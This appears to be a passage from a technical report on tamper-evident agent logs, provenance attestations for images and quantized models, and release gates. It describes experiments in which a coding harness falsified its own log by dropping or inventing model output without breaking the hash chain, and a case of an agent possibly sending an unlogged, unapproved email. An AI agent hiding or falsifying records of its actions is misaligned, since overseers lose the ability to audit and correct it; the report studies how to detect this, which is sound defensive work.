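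People outside these companies have even less information. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what the agent did, two clearly showed a way to recover from a wrong action, and only one clearly showed a way for affected people to challenge such an action. Companies may have procedures they don't publish, but someone whose booking an agent cancelled still needs an identifier for that action before anyone can look it up. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving users, auditors and affected people different views tied to the same identifier.

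### Hash chains and deleted files

A *hash chain* makes changes to a log visible. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it:

prevᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ₋₁)

If someone edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. To hide the edit, they would have to recompute every later entry.

Rotation breaks the hash chain by deleting its earliest entries. If the system deletes entries 1 to 40,000 on schedule, entry 40,001 contains the hash of an entry that nobody has. A checking program that starts at entry 1 will report a failure every time, and operators will soon learn to ignore it. A program that starts at the oldest remaining entry will pass, but it would also pass if someone had deleted an afternoon of embarrassing entries along with the expired files. If the software starts a new chain in each file, deleting a whole file leaves no break.

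A signed checkpoint keeps a record of which entries log rotation deleted. Before deleting a file, the system signs a short statement with the numbers of the file's first and last entries, the hash of the last entry, the date and the reason for deletion. If the file held entries 1 to 40,000, the hash stored in entry 40,001 must match the one in the checkpoint. When it does, an investigator knows that the 40,000 entries existed, that they expired under a stated rule and that nothing is missing between them and the surviving log, although their content is gone.

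Bindschaedler and colleagues build checkpoints into the log. They group events into batches, compute one hash *M*ₜ for each batch and chain the batches together:

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

where ‖ joins the two values. Each *R*ₜ takes up 32 bytes, so a company can keep these long after it deletes the events. If a batch goes missing, the next value refers to a predecessor that nobody can produce.

Someone outside the company should hold a copy of the log's checkpoints, because an operator with the only copy and the signing key can rewrite the entire log, build a new hash chain and sign it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their checkpoints on a public blockchain, which costs $2.30 per 100,000 events in batches of 100. They consider this worthwhile mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed in advance whom to trust. For internal audits, they say, a hash chain on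 storage that nobody can overwrite is enough.

In tests on artificial workloads, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to show different people different histories, with no false alarms. It does not guarantee that every event reaches the log, a goal that Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude.

### An intact log can be incomplete

A log has *integrity* if nobody has changed its entries since the software wrote them, and *completeness* if the software wrote an entry for every event. In Zhao's case, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which every such email must pass through, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the harness didn't log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account.

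Zhao proves that no amount of signing can close this gap. Imagine two possible histories of the same month:

1. The agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with approval, and logs both.
2. The agent sends *a* and *b* with approval and *c* without it, but logs only *a* and *b*.

The signed log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in each. But the claim "every email had approval" is true in the first history and false in the second, so the only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable". The proof holds whether the entry is missing because of fraud or a software fault.

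Disproving the claim that the agent sent no unapproved emails takes less evidence than supporting it. A single email in the gateway's log disproves the claim if a complete list of approvals has no entry for that email. Supporting the claim requires a record that would have shown any unapproved email, which the agent's side can't supply itself.

Zhao cites an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*. They modified a coding harness called aider so that it kept a hash chain over its own log and wrote false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain flagged none of the 28, because the harness computed each hash after falsifying the text.

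The researchers also kept a second log outside the harness. One part recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, and another recorded every program the harness started and every file it changed. They compared the two logs and counted anything only in the outside log as an omission and anything only in the harness's log as an invention or a change. The comparison flagged all 28 runs.

The researchers knew what they were looking for in that test, which made it easy. In a harder test, they fixed the rules before the logs existed and examined each log without access to the original. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented or changed text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. On an earlier set, it had found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs until they added exceptions for text that harnesses legitimately write.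 All the tasks lasted seven minutes or less.

These alterations were deliberate, but the outside log also revealed an ordinary fault in SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent as released, and in 19 of 28 runs its log looked complete but lacked calls that the model had tried to make. Rejected calls do no damage, but an investigator would want to know what the model attempted.

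Of the 365 unaltered logs in the study, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. Most harness logs were accurate, but nothing in a log shows whether it is one of the accurate ones. Careful reading doesn't help much. Of the AI models that Dai and colleagues tested on spotting altered logs, two detected about half. A third model detected 85%, but it also wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered logs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they audited keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

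The second log, as stored in the study, took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked. It also duplicates personal data, so Zhao recommends that it contain only the fields needed for the decision. For the firm's emails, these could be the recipient, the hash of the attachment, the time and the sending account. The two logs need similar retention periods. If the gateway deletes its entries after 25 days, an auditor who arrives on day 81 has nothing to compare with the agent's log.

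### Counters and heartbeats

Two simple additions reveal many of the gaps that routine processing leaves. A *counter* numbers each event in sequence, so a log that goes from 1,042 to 1,045 has lost two entries. A *heartbeat* is an entry the software writes at fixed intervals, such as every minute, even when the agent is idle. It should include the counter's latest number and go to a separate machine.

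| What happened | What the counter shows | What the heartbeat shows |
|---|---|---|
| Entries vanished from the middle of the log | A gap | Nothing unusual |
| The newest entries vanished | No gap | A higher number than the last entry |
| Logging stopped | No gap until it resumes | Missing heartbeats |
| The agent was idle | No gap | Regular heartbeats with the same number |
| The harness never created an entry | No gap | Nothing unusual |

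The last row is the SWE-agent fault, which only an outside record can expose. For larger steps such as approvals and retries, Nian and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in which the software marks the start and end of each step. A start without an end then shows that something is missing. If both markers are missing, an auditor still can't tell whether the step was skipped or just not recorded.

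The software has to number events before it samples or filters them, because numbering only the entries it keeps would make a 5% sample look like a complete log. The sample will then have many gaps in its numbering, so the software should also record how many entries it dropped on purpose. If it kept five of events 1,001 to 1,100 and recorded dropping 94, one event is unaccounted for, and someone can investigate while the other records still exist.

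A heartbeat can also include the age of the oldest log entry, which would have given the firm with the 50 GB limit some warning. When use rises tenfold, the age falls by nine days each day. An alert set at 20 days would go off about 13 hours after the rise, while the firm still had 20 days of logs to copy elsewhere.

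## Checks and proofs that make a broken record visible

A missing entry in a numbered log is easy to spot because the sequence skips a number. Pictures and models have no such sequence, so a missing record leaves no visible gap. Software can make the loss visible by writing a signed statement, or *attestation*, whenever it converts a file, and by keeping a list of the records each file should have.

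### A signed statement for each conversion

Software companies already use attestations to show which source code a program came from. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a format that ties a claim to one or more files by their hashes. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard, specifies what a claim about how a file was built should contain. SLSA is for ordinary software, but its main fields also suit a quantized model.

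| Field | What it records | Possible entry for a 4-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| subject | Hash of the output | The 4-bit file |
| resolvedDependencies | Hashes of the inputs | The original weights, the calibration file and the quantization program |
| buildType | The kind of conversion | A link to a description of the quantization process |
| externalParameters | The user's settings | The format, and any tensors kept at higher precision |
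| builder.id | The service that ran the conversion | A hosted build service |

A user who downloads the 4-bit file can hash it, find the statement with the same hash and read the hash of the original weights. If the original developer signed those weights, they can follow the signatures back to that developer. The published GGUF files that Liu and Tsai tried to recreate had no such link to the original weights.

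in-toto matches files purely by hash, and the file name is optional. This would prevent the problem of the copied safety score, because a test report in this format applies only to the exact file that someone tested. If a model consists of several files, the user has to check each of them.

A statement can pass every check and still be incomplete. Even at SLSA's highest build level, the list of inputs is only "best effort", so it could omit the calibration file. SLSA also treats an empty field the same as an absent one. An empty list of inputs could therefore mean that the conversion had no inputs or that nobody recorded them. People who publish quantized models would need to agree on stricter rules, such as always including the hash of the quantization program, which would identify the exact build.

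### Whom the reader has to trust

An attestation is only as reliable as the service that signs it. Under SLSA, users also have to trust the service's hardware and staff. If a hobbyist quantizes a model at home and signs the statement, users have to rely on the hobbyist's honesty. From SLSA's build level 2 upwards, the build service writes and signs the statement itself. Level 3 adds protection against people who use the service and try to forge a statement or interfere with somebody else's job. SLSA relies on build services because experts can closely examine a few of them, but not thousands of uploaders.

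A trustworthy service that quantizes the weights exactly as it says can still produce an unsafe model. An SLSA level covers only one file, so a 4-bit model can have level 3 even if nobody knows where the original weights came from.

Similarly, when a C2PA program resizes a signed photograph, the new manifest lists the original as the "parent", but readers have to trust that the program started from the right photograph and changed only its size.

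Some signers protect their keys much better than others. Young and colleagues report that C2PA's conformance programme has enforced security levels for signing certificates since version 2.3 of the standard. They suggest that platforms find ways to show users the difference.

### Content delivery networks that re-sign pictures

Cloudflare, a large content delivery network, can preserve manifests when it resizes pictures. Allen's *Preserving content provenance by integrating Content Credentials into Cloudflare Images* gives a simplified example in which Cloudflare shrinks a Nikon photograph from 8256×5504 to 800×533 pixels. The smaller file contains Nikon's unchanged manifest and a new one signed by Cloudflare. The new manifest records both sizes and the identifier of Nikon's claim.

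Cloudflare customers have to switch on the setting that preserves Content Credentials. According to Cloudflare's *Preserve Content Credentials*, the network always discards existing credentials when the setting is off. The February 2025 announcement led to headlines such as PetaPixel's *Cloudflare Joins CAI and Enables Content Credentials for 20% of the Internet* (2025), but that figure covers all the sites that could preserve manifests, including those that haven't switched the setting on.

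Fastly, another network, also strips metadata by default to keep files small. Since 2026, all customers of its image service can turn on an option that keeps the manifest and signs a new one for Fastly's own changes. This adds about 12.5 KB to each picture, plus an embedded thumbnail. The 12.5 KB is about 6% of a 200 KB photograph but would more than double the size of a 10 KB preview. C2PA allows compressed manifests for such cases, and Fastly is exploring manifests stored outside the picture.

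ImageKit's *Content Credentials (C2PA)* describes a similar service that signs transformed pictures and lists the edits, including any made with AI. The new signature can be valid even if the camera's manifest has been lost, so before relying on such a service, a publisher should send a signed photograph through it and check that the manifest is still in the result.

### Proving an edit without trusting the editor

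Datta, Chen and Boneh, in *VerITAS*, object that re-signing forces readers to trust the editing program and the security of its key. Open-source programs typically have no way to protect a key. They propose using a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. The editor proves that they know an original picture *w* and a signature *σ* such that

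*f*(*w*) = *x*, and *σ* is a valid signature on *w*

where *x* is the published picture and *f* is the edit, such as a crop. Readers receive *x*, a description of *f*, the camera's public key and the proof. They never see *w*, so the parts that the editor cropped out or blurred stay private.

The hardest part is proving that the signature covers the original picture, because the proof has to include every step of hashing about 90 MB of data. The usual hash function, SHA-256, is far too complicated for this. VerITAS instead has the camera use a simpler hash,

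*h* = *Av*

where *v* is the list of the picture's colour values and *A* is a fixed public matrix with 128 rows. To avoid checking all 128 rows separately, the proof combines them using a random vector *r* and checks that

*r* · *h* = (*r*ᵀ*A*) · *v*

If *h* is wrong, the two sides agree with probability only 1/*q*, where *q* is the number of values the arithmetic allows (about 2⁶⁴ in one version). The proof must also show that every entry in *v* is between 0 and 255. Without this limit, a forger could easily find a different list of numbers with the same hash.

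Datta and colleagues report that creating a proof for a 30-megapixel photograph takes just under an hour and costs about $2.42 in rented computing. If the signer is an AI company with powerful servers, it can prepare a different kind of hash that reduces the time to under five minutes and the cost to $0.09. Preparing that hash took 15 to 19 GB of memory, far more than a camera has. Checking a proof takes about two seconds in a web browser.

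### Faster proofs and smaller proofs

These systems have improved quickly. *ZK-IMG* (2022), an early one, used about 305 GB of memory to prove that someone had sharpened a 1280×720 picture. *VIMz* (Dziembowski, Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh, 2025) did the same with 2.8 GB by processing the picture row by row and folding each step into a single compact proof. On a midrange laptop, it took about three minutes to prove that a picture of that size had been resized.

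*HyperVerITAS* (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026) compares four systems on a laptop with 36 GB of memory. Each had to prove that a picture was a 50% crop of a signed 33-megapixel original. One of them, TilesProof-MT, divides the picture into tiles and proves each separately.

| System | Time to create the proof | Memory | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperVerITAS | 6.7 minutes | 27 GB | 63 seconds | 363 MB |
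| TilesProof-MT | 30 minutes | 3 GB | 297 seconds | 129 KB |
| VIMz | 112 minutes | 9 GB | 0.5 seconds | 11 KB |
| VerITAS | Ran out of memory above 4 megapixels | – | – | – |

HyperVerITAS is the fastest for the editor but would be impractical on a news site, because each reader would have to download a proof more than three times the size of the uncompressed original. If 10,000 readers checked the picture, their computers would spend a total of 175 hours on it, compared with 1.4 hours for VIMz. Greiner and colleagues also tested a version of HyperVerITAS with proofs of about 55 KB, but it ran out of memory above 8 megapixels, and checking a proof for an 8-megapixel image took 50 seconds.

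For publishers that only crop pictures, *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) proposes a signature that remains valid after cropping. The signature is smaller and faster than a zero-knowledge proof but can't cover other edits.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also protect the private parts of a manifest. In *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Awan and Collomosse (2026) replace a photograph's exact location with a proof that the photographer was close to a public reference point. A witness could show that a picture comes from a certain city square without revealing which window they took it from. These proofs take seconds to create and milliseconds to check, because they cover one hidden field instead of millions of pixels.

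### What a proof of editing leaves open

The proof still depends on the original signature. For example, a forger could have started with a valid signature from the Nikon camera that signed an AI image. Permitted edits can also mislead people, such as a crop that removes the person holding a weapon.

These systems also support only certain edits. Dziembowski and colleagues tested cropping, resizing, blurring, sharpening and changes of colour or brightness, and say that rotations may require a lot of computation or be incompatible with their method. Greiner and colleagues have so far implemented only cropping and conversion to greyscale. The timing tests for VerITAS, VIMz and HyperVerITAS don't include JPEG compression, which almost every news site uses. If a site compresses the picture after the editor creates the proof, the pixel values change and the proof no longer matches. A zero-knowledge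 proof therefore breaks as easily as an ordinary hash unless it covers the last conversion before the picture reaches the reader.

These systems also have trouble with existing photographs, because they need cameras to use hashes other than SHA-256, which C2PA recommends. They can also fail to keep the original picture private. Greiner and colleagues found that VerITAS reveals the rounding errors from a conversion to grey, which may be enough to reconstruct the original. Their own system hides these errors.

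### Proofs for converted models

This research has covered only images. Datta and colleagues suggest that their techniques would work for other large sets of signed data, such as health or financial records, but they didn't test them on a model's weights.

A 33-megapixel photograph has about 100 million colour values, while a medium-sized open model has 7 billion weights, 70 times as many. If time and memory grew in proportion, HyperVerITAS would need about eight hours and well over a terabyte of memory just to prove that someone had selected half of the weights, and VIMz would need more than five days. Quantization is also a more complicated calculation than cropping.

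For an open model, such a proof would have little advantage over repeating the conversion and comparing the hashes, as long as the publisher shares the details needed to repeat it. A proof would be more useful to a company that keeps its original weights secret but wants to show that the 4-bit model it released came from the one an outside laboratory tested.

For now, people who convert models have to rely on attestations and repeated conversions. Neither helps if the attestation disappears, so the software also has to detect missing attestations.

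### Test files with known records

A publisher can test its own pipeline by regularly sending through files whose records it already knows. A useful set for pictures would include:

- a signed file in each format and size that the site handles;
- a signed file with a location that the software should redact;
- a file with a deliberately broken hash, which the checks should reject;
- an ordinary unsigned file, which should pass without an alarm.

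The broken file tests the checking program itself. Without the file, a program that has crashed or is set to accept everything would look the same as one that has found no problems.

The publisher should run these tests after every software change, and also every day, because an outside supplier can change its service without telling anyone. Choosing the files deliberately is much more efficient than picking them at random. If a fault affects a share *s* of all files, the chance that *n* random test files all miss it is

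(1 − *s*)ⁿ

A test needs 59 random files to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 5% of files. If the fault affects only WebP files, one signed WebP file is enough.

A team that releases models can do the same with a tiny signed model and an old test report. The release software should refuse the model. If it doesn't, it would probably also accept a real model with an old report.

### A list of expected records

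Test files reveal faults that affect a whole class of files, but they can miss faults that affect a single picture, such as a failed connection to the signing service. To catch these, the publisher can keep a list of the records that each real file should have at each stage. The receiving server creates the first entry before any other software opens the file. The entry contains an internal identifier, the file's hash and the records that came with the file. After each stage, the software compares the result with the list.

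At every stage, the numbers should balance:

records in + records added − records removed on purpose = records out

If 1,000 signed pictures enter the resizing stage and the software redacts five whole manifests to protect sources, 995 pictures should come out with a manifest. If only 990 do, five manifests are missing without explanation. The list of redactions has to be stored outside the files, because a program that strips a manifest would also strip a list stored with it.

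The list also lets software report more useful results than "valid" or "not valid".

| Status | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The expected record matches this exact file | Continue |
| Missing | The list includes a record that did not arrive | Stop and examine the last stage |
| Invalid | A record arrived, but its signature or hash fails | Stop and compare the file with the stored original |
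| Outdated | The record is genuine but describes an earlier version | Repeat the test or sign a new record |
| Removed on purpose | A written rule required the deletion | Continue and keep the reason |
| Not checked | The checking program failed or can't read the file | Try again, and stop if it fails again |

An ordinary C2PA validator can't report "missing", because it has no such list.

The software needs the conversion attestations to tell "outdated" from "invalid". Suppose a test report contains the hash of file *y*, and the team wants to release file *x*. If the two files have the same hash, the report applies. If the hashes differ but a chain of attestations leads from *y* to *x*, the report is outdated. If there is no chain, the report may belong to an unrelated model. A report can also become too old when the file hasn't changed. A draft SLSA format for software components records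 a scan's result with the file's hash and the time of the scan, so a company could, for example, reject results older than 90 days.

### Release gates

A *release gate* is a program that blocks a file's release until the required checks pass. SLSA warns that detecting a failed check does little good unless a person or an automated system acts on it. Its example is a software registry that rejects a package at upload unless it came from the right source code.

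The gate must be at least as strict about missing records as about broken ones. If it stops files with an invalid manifest but allows files with none, a program can turn a refusal into an approval by deleting the manifest. Under a similar SLSA rule, deleting an optional field should not change a "deny" decision to an "allow". With a list of expected records, the gate can stop a picture that lost its manifest and still allow one that never had a manifest.

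### One release from start to finish

Suppose a news site publishes signed photographs and uses an AI model to write captions for them. The site has tested how often the model refuses to name private people in a picture. It now wants to quantize the model so it can run on cheaper computers.

A photographer sends in a picture from a Nikon camera. The receiving server verifies the manifest and adds it to the list. The delivery network then makes a copy 800 pixels wide, which the site posts on LinkedIn.

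| Stage | What the check compares | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Nikon's manifest with the file | Verified |
| Resize, with preservation switched off | The new file with the list | Missing |
| Resize again, with preservation switched on | The network's new manifest with the file, and its parent with the list | Verified |
| Upload to LinkedIn | The copy that other users can download with the list | Missing |

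Without the list, no one would have noticed the two missing manifests. The site can fix the resizing stage by changing one setting. It could also audit the manifest and watermark together here, to catch an AI picture with a misleading manifest.

It can't fix LinkedIn, so it should record the platform as a known loss, raise an alarm only if the situation changes, and store the manifest in a repository where people can find it by watermark or fingerprint.

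The original model refuses 95% of the team's 2,000 test requests. The team decides in advance to accept a drop of no more than 2 percentage points.

| Stage | What the check compares | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit conversion | The attestation's hashes with the original and the new file | Verified |
| First attempt to release | The hash in the test report with the 4-bit file | Outdated |
| New test of the 4-bit file | The new report with the file, and its result with the limit | Verified, but the model refuses only 81% |
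| 5-bit conversion | The old test reports with the 5-bit file | Outdated |
| Test of the 5-bit file | The new report with the file, and its result with the limit | Verified, and the model refuses 94.6% |
| Loading on the server | The hash of the loaded file with the approved one | Verified |

The 4-bit file fails the gate even though all its records are in order, because a gate must also check the result. If the team had many versions, the refusal-template screen could help it decide which to test first. The original and 5-bit models gave different results on 5% of the requests. With 2,000 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the drop has an upper bound of about 1.4 points, which is within the limit.

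The last check matters because a server can easily load the wrong model file from an old folder. Once the model is running, the software should write the file's hash into every log entry, alongside the counters and checkpoints that protect the log. An investigator can then trace a bad caption to the exact model and its test report.

### What the checks cost

The ordinary checks add little data. If the site handled a million pictures a day and 0.1% of them arrived with credentials, the list would grow by 200 KB a day at 200 bytes per entry. Fastly's extra data for those 1,000 pictures would total 12.5 MB plus thumbnails, although the site would pay to send it again each time someone viewed a picture.

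Zero-knowledge proofs would cost much more. At $2.42 per proof, a site handling 1,000 camera photographs a day would spend $2,420 daily. Each proof takes nearly an hour, so the work would keep about 40 large machines busy around the clock. A site might reasonably create proofs only for the few pictures whose authenticity people are likely to dispute, and re-sign the rest.

For models, the main extra work is repeating the safety tests. A team that makes eight quantized versions has to test all eight or release fewer. Releasing fewer is often sensible, since users rarely need all eight.

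### False alarms

People soon ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. The list of expected records avoids most false alarms because it covers only files that had a record on arrival. If the site receives a million pictures a day and 1,000 of them arrive with a manifest, it can get at most 1,000 loss alerts a day at each stage, even if it loses every manifest. If the alerts all have the same cause, such as a changed setting, the software can combine them into one.

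Searching every picture for traces of a lost record would work much worse. The best TrustMark detector in the tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues wrongly flagged 5.9% of unmarked images. At that rate, the 999,000 pictures without credentials would cause about 59,000 false alarms a day. Even if the site lost all 1,000 real manifests and the detector found every one, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be genuine. The 5.9% includes alarms on altered copies, so checking each picture once should cause fewer false alarms, but even a quarter as many would be nearly 15,000 a day.

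The list can't include a manifest that disappeared before the picture reached the site. A watermark detector can find some of these pictures, especially if it looks up each key in a registry before reporting anything. Because it finds only some of them, it is useful for an occasional survey of suppliers but a poor basis for an alarm.

### Blocked releases

Even a good gate will sometimes stop a release for no good reason. If a release has to pass *k* independent checks and each wrongly fails with probability *p*, the chance of a wrongful stop is

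1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Ten checks that each raise a false alarm 1% of the time would wrongly stop nearly one release in ten. A team under pressure would soon find a way around them. It is better to let only a few important checks stop a release and have the others create tasks for later review.

The gate's strictness should depend on what happens while a release waits. A new version of a model can usually wait a day for its tests because the old version keeps running, but a photograph of an earthquake may be worthless a day later. If the photograph's manifest disappears during resizing, the site could publish the picture immediately, note that it holds the signed original, and repair the file afterwards.

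A team may have to release an urgent fix to a model before all the tests are finished, because the old version may be dangerous. A named person should then sign an exception that gives the file's hash, the missing tests, the reason and an expiry date. If nobody has completed the tests by that date, the gate should report the exception as expired and alert the person who signed it.
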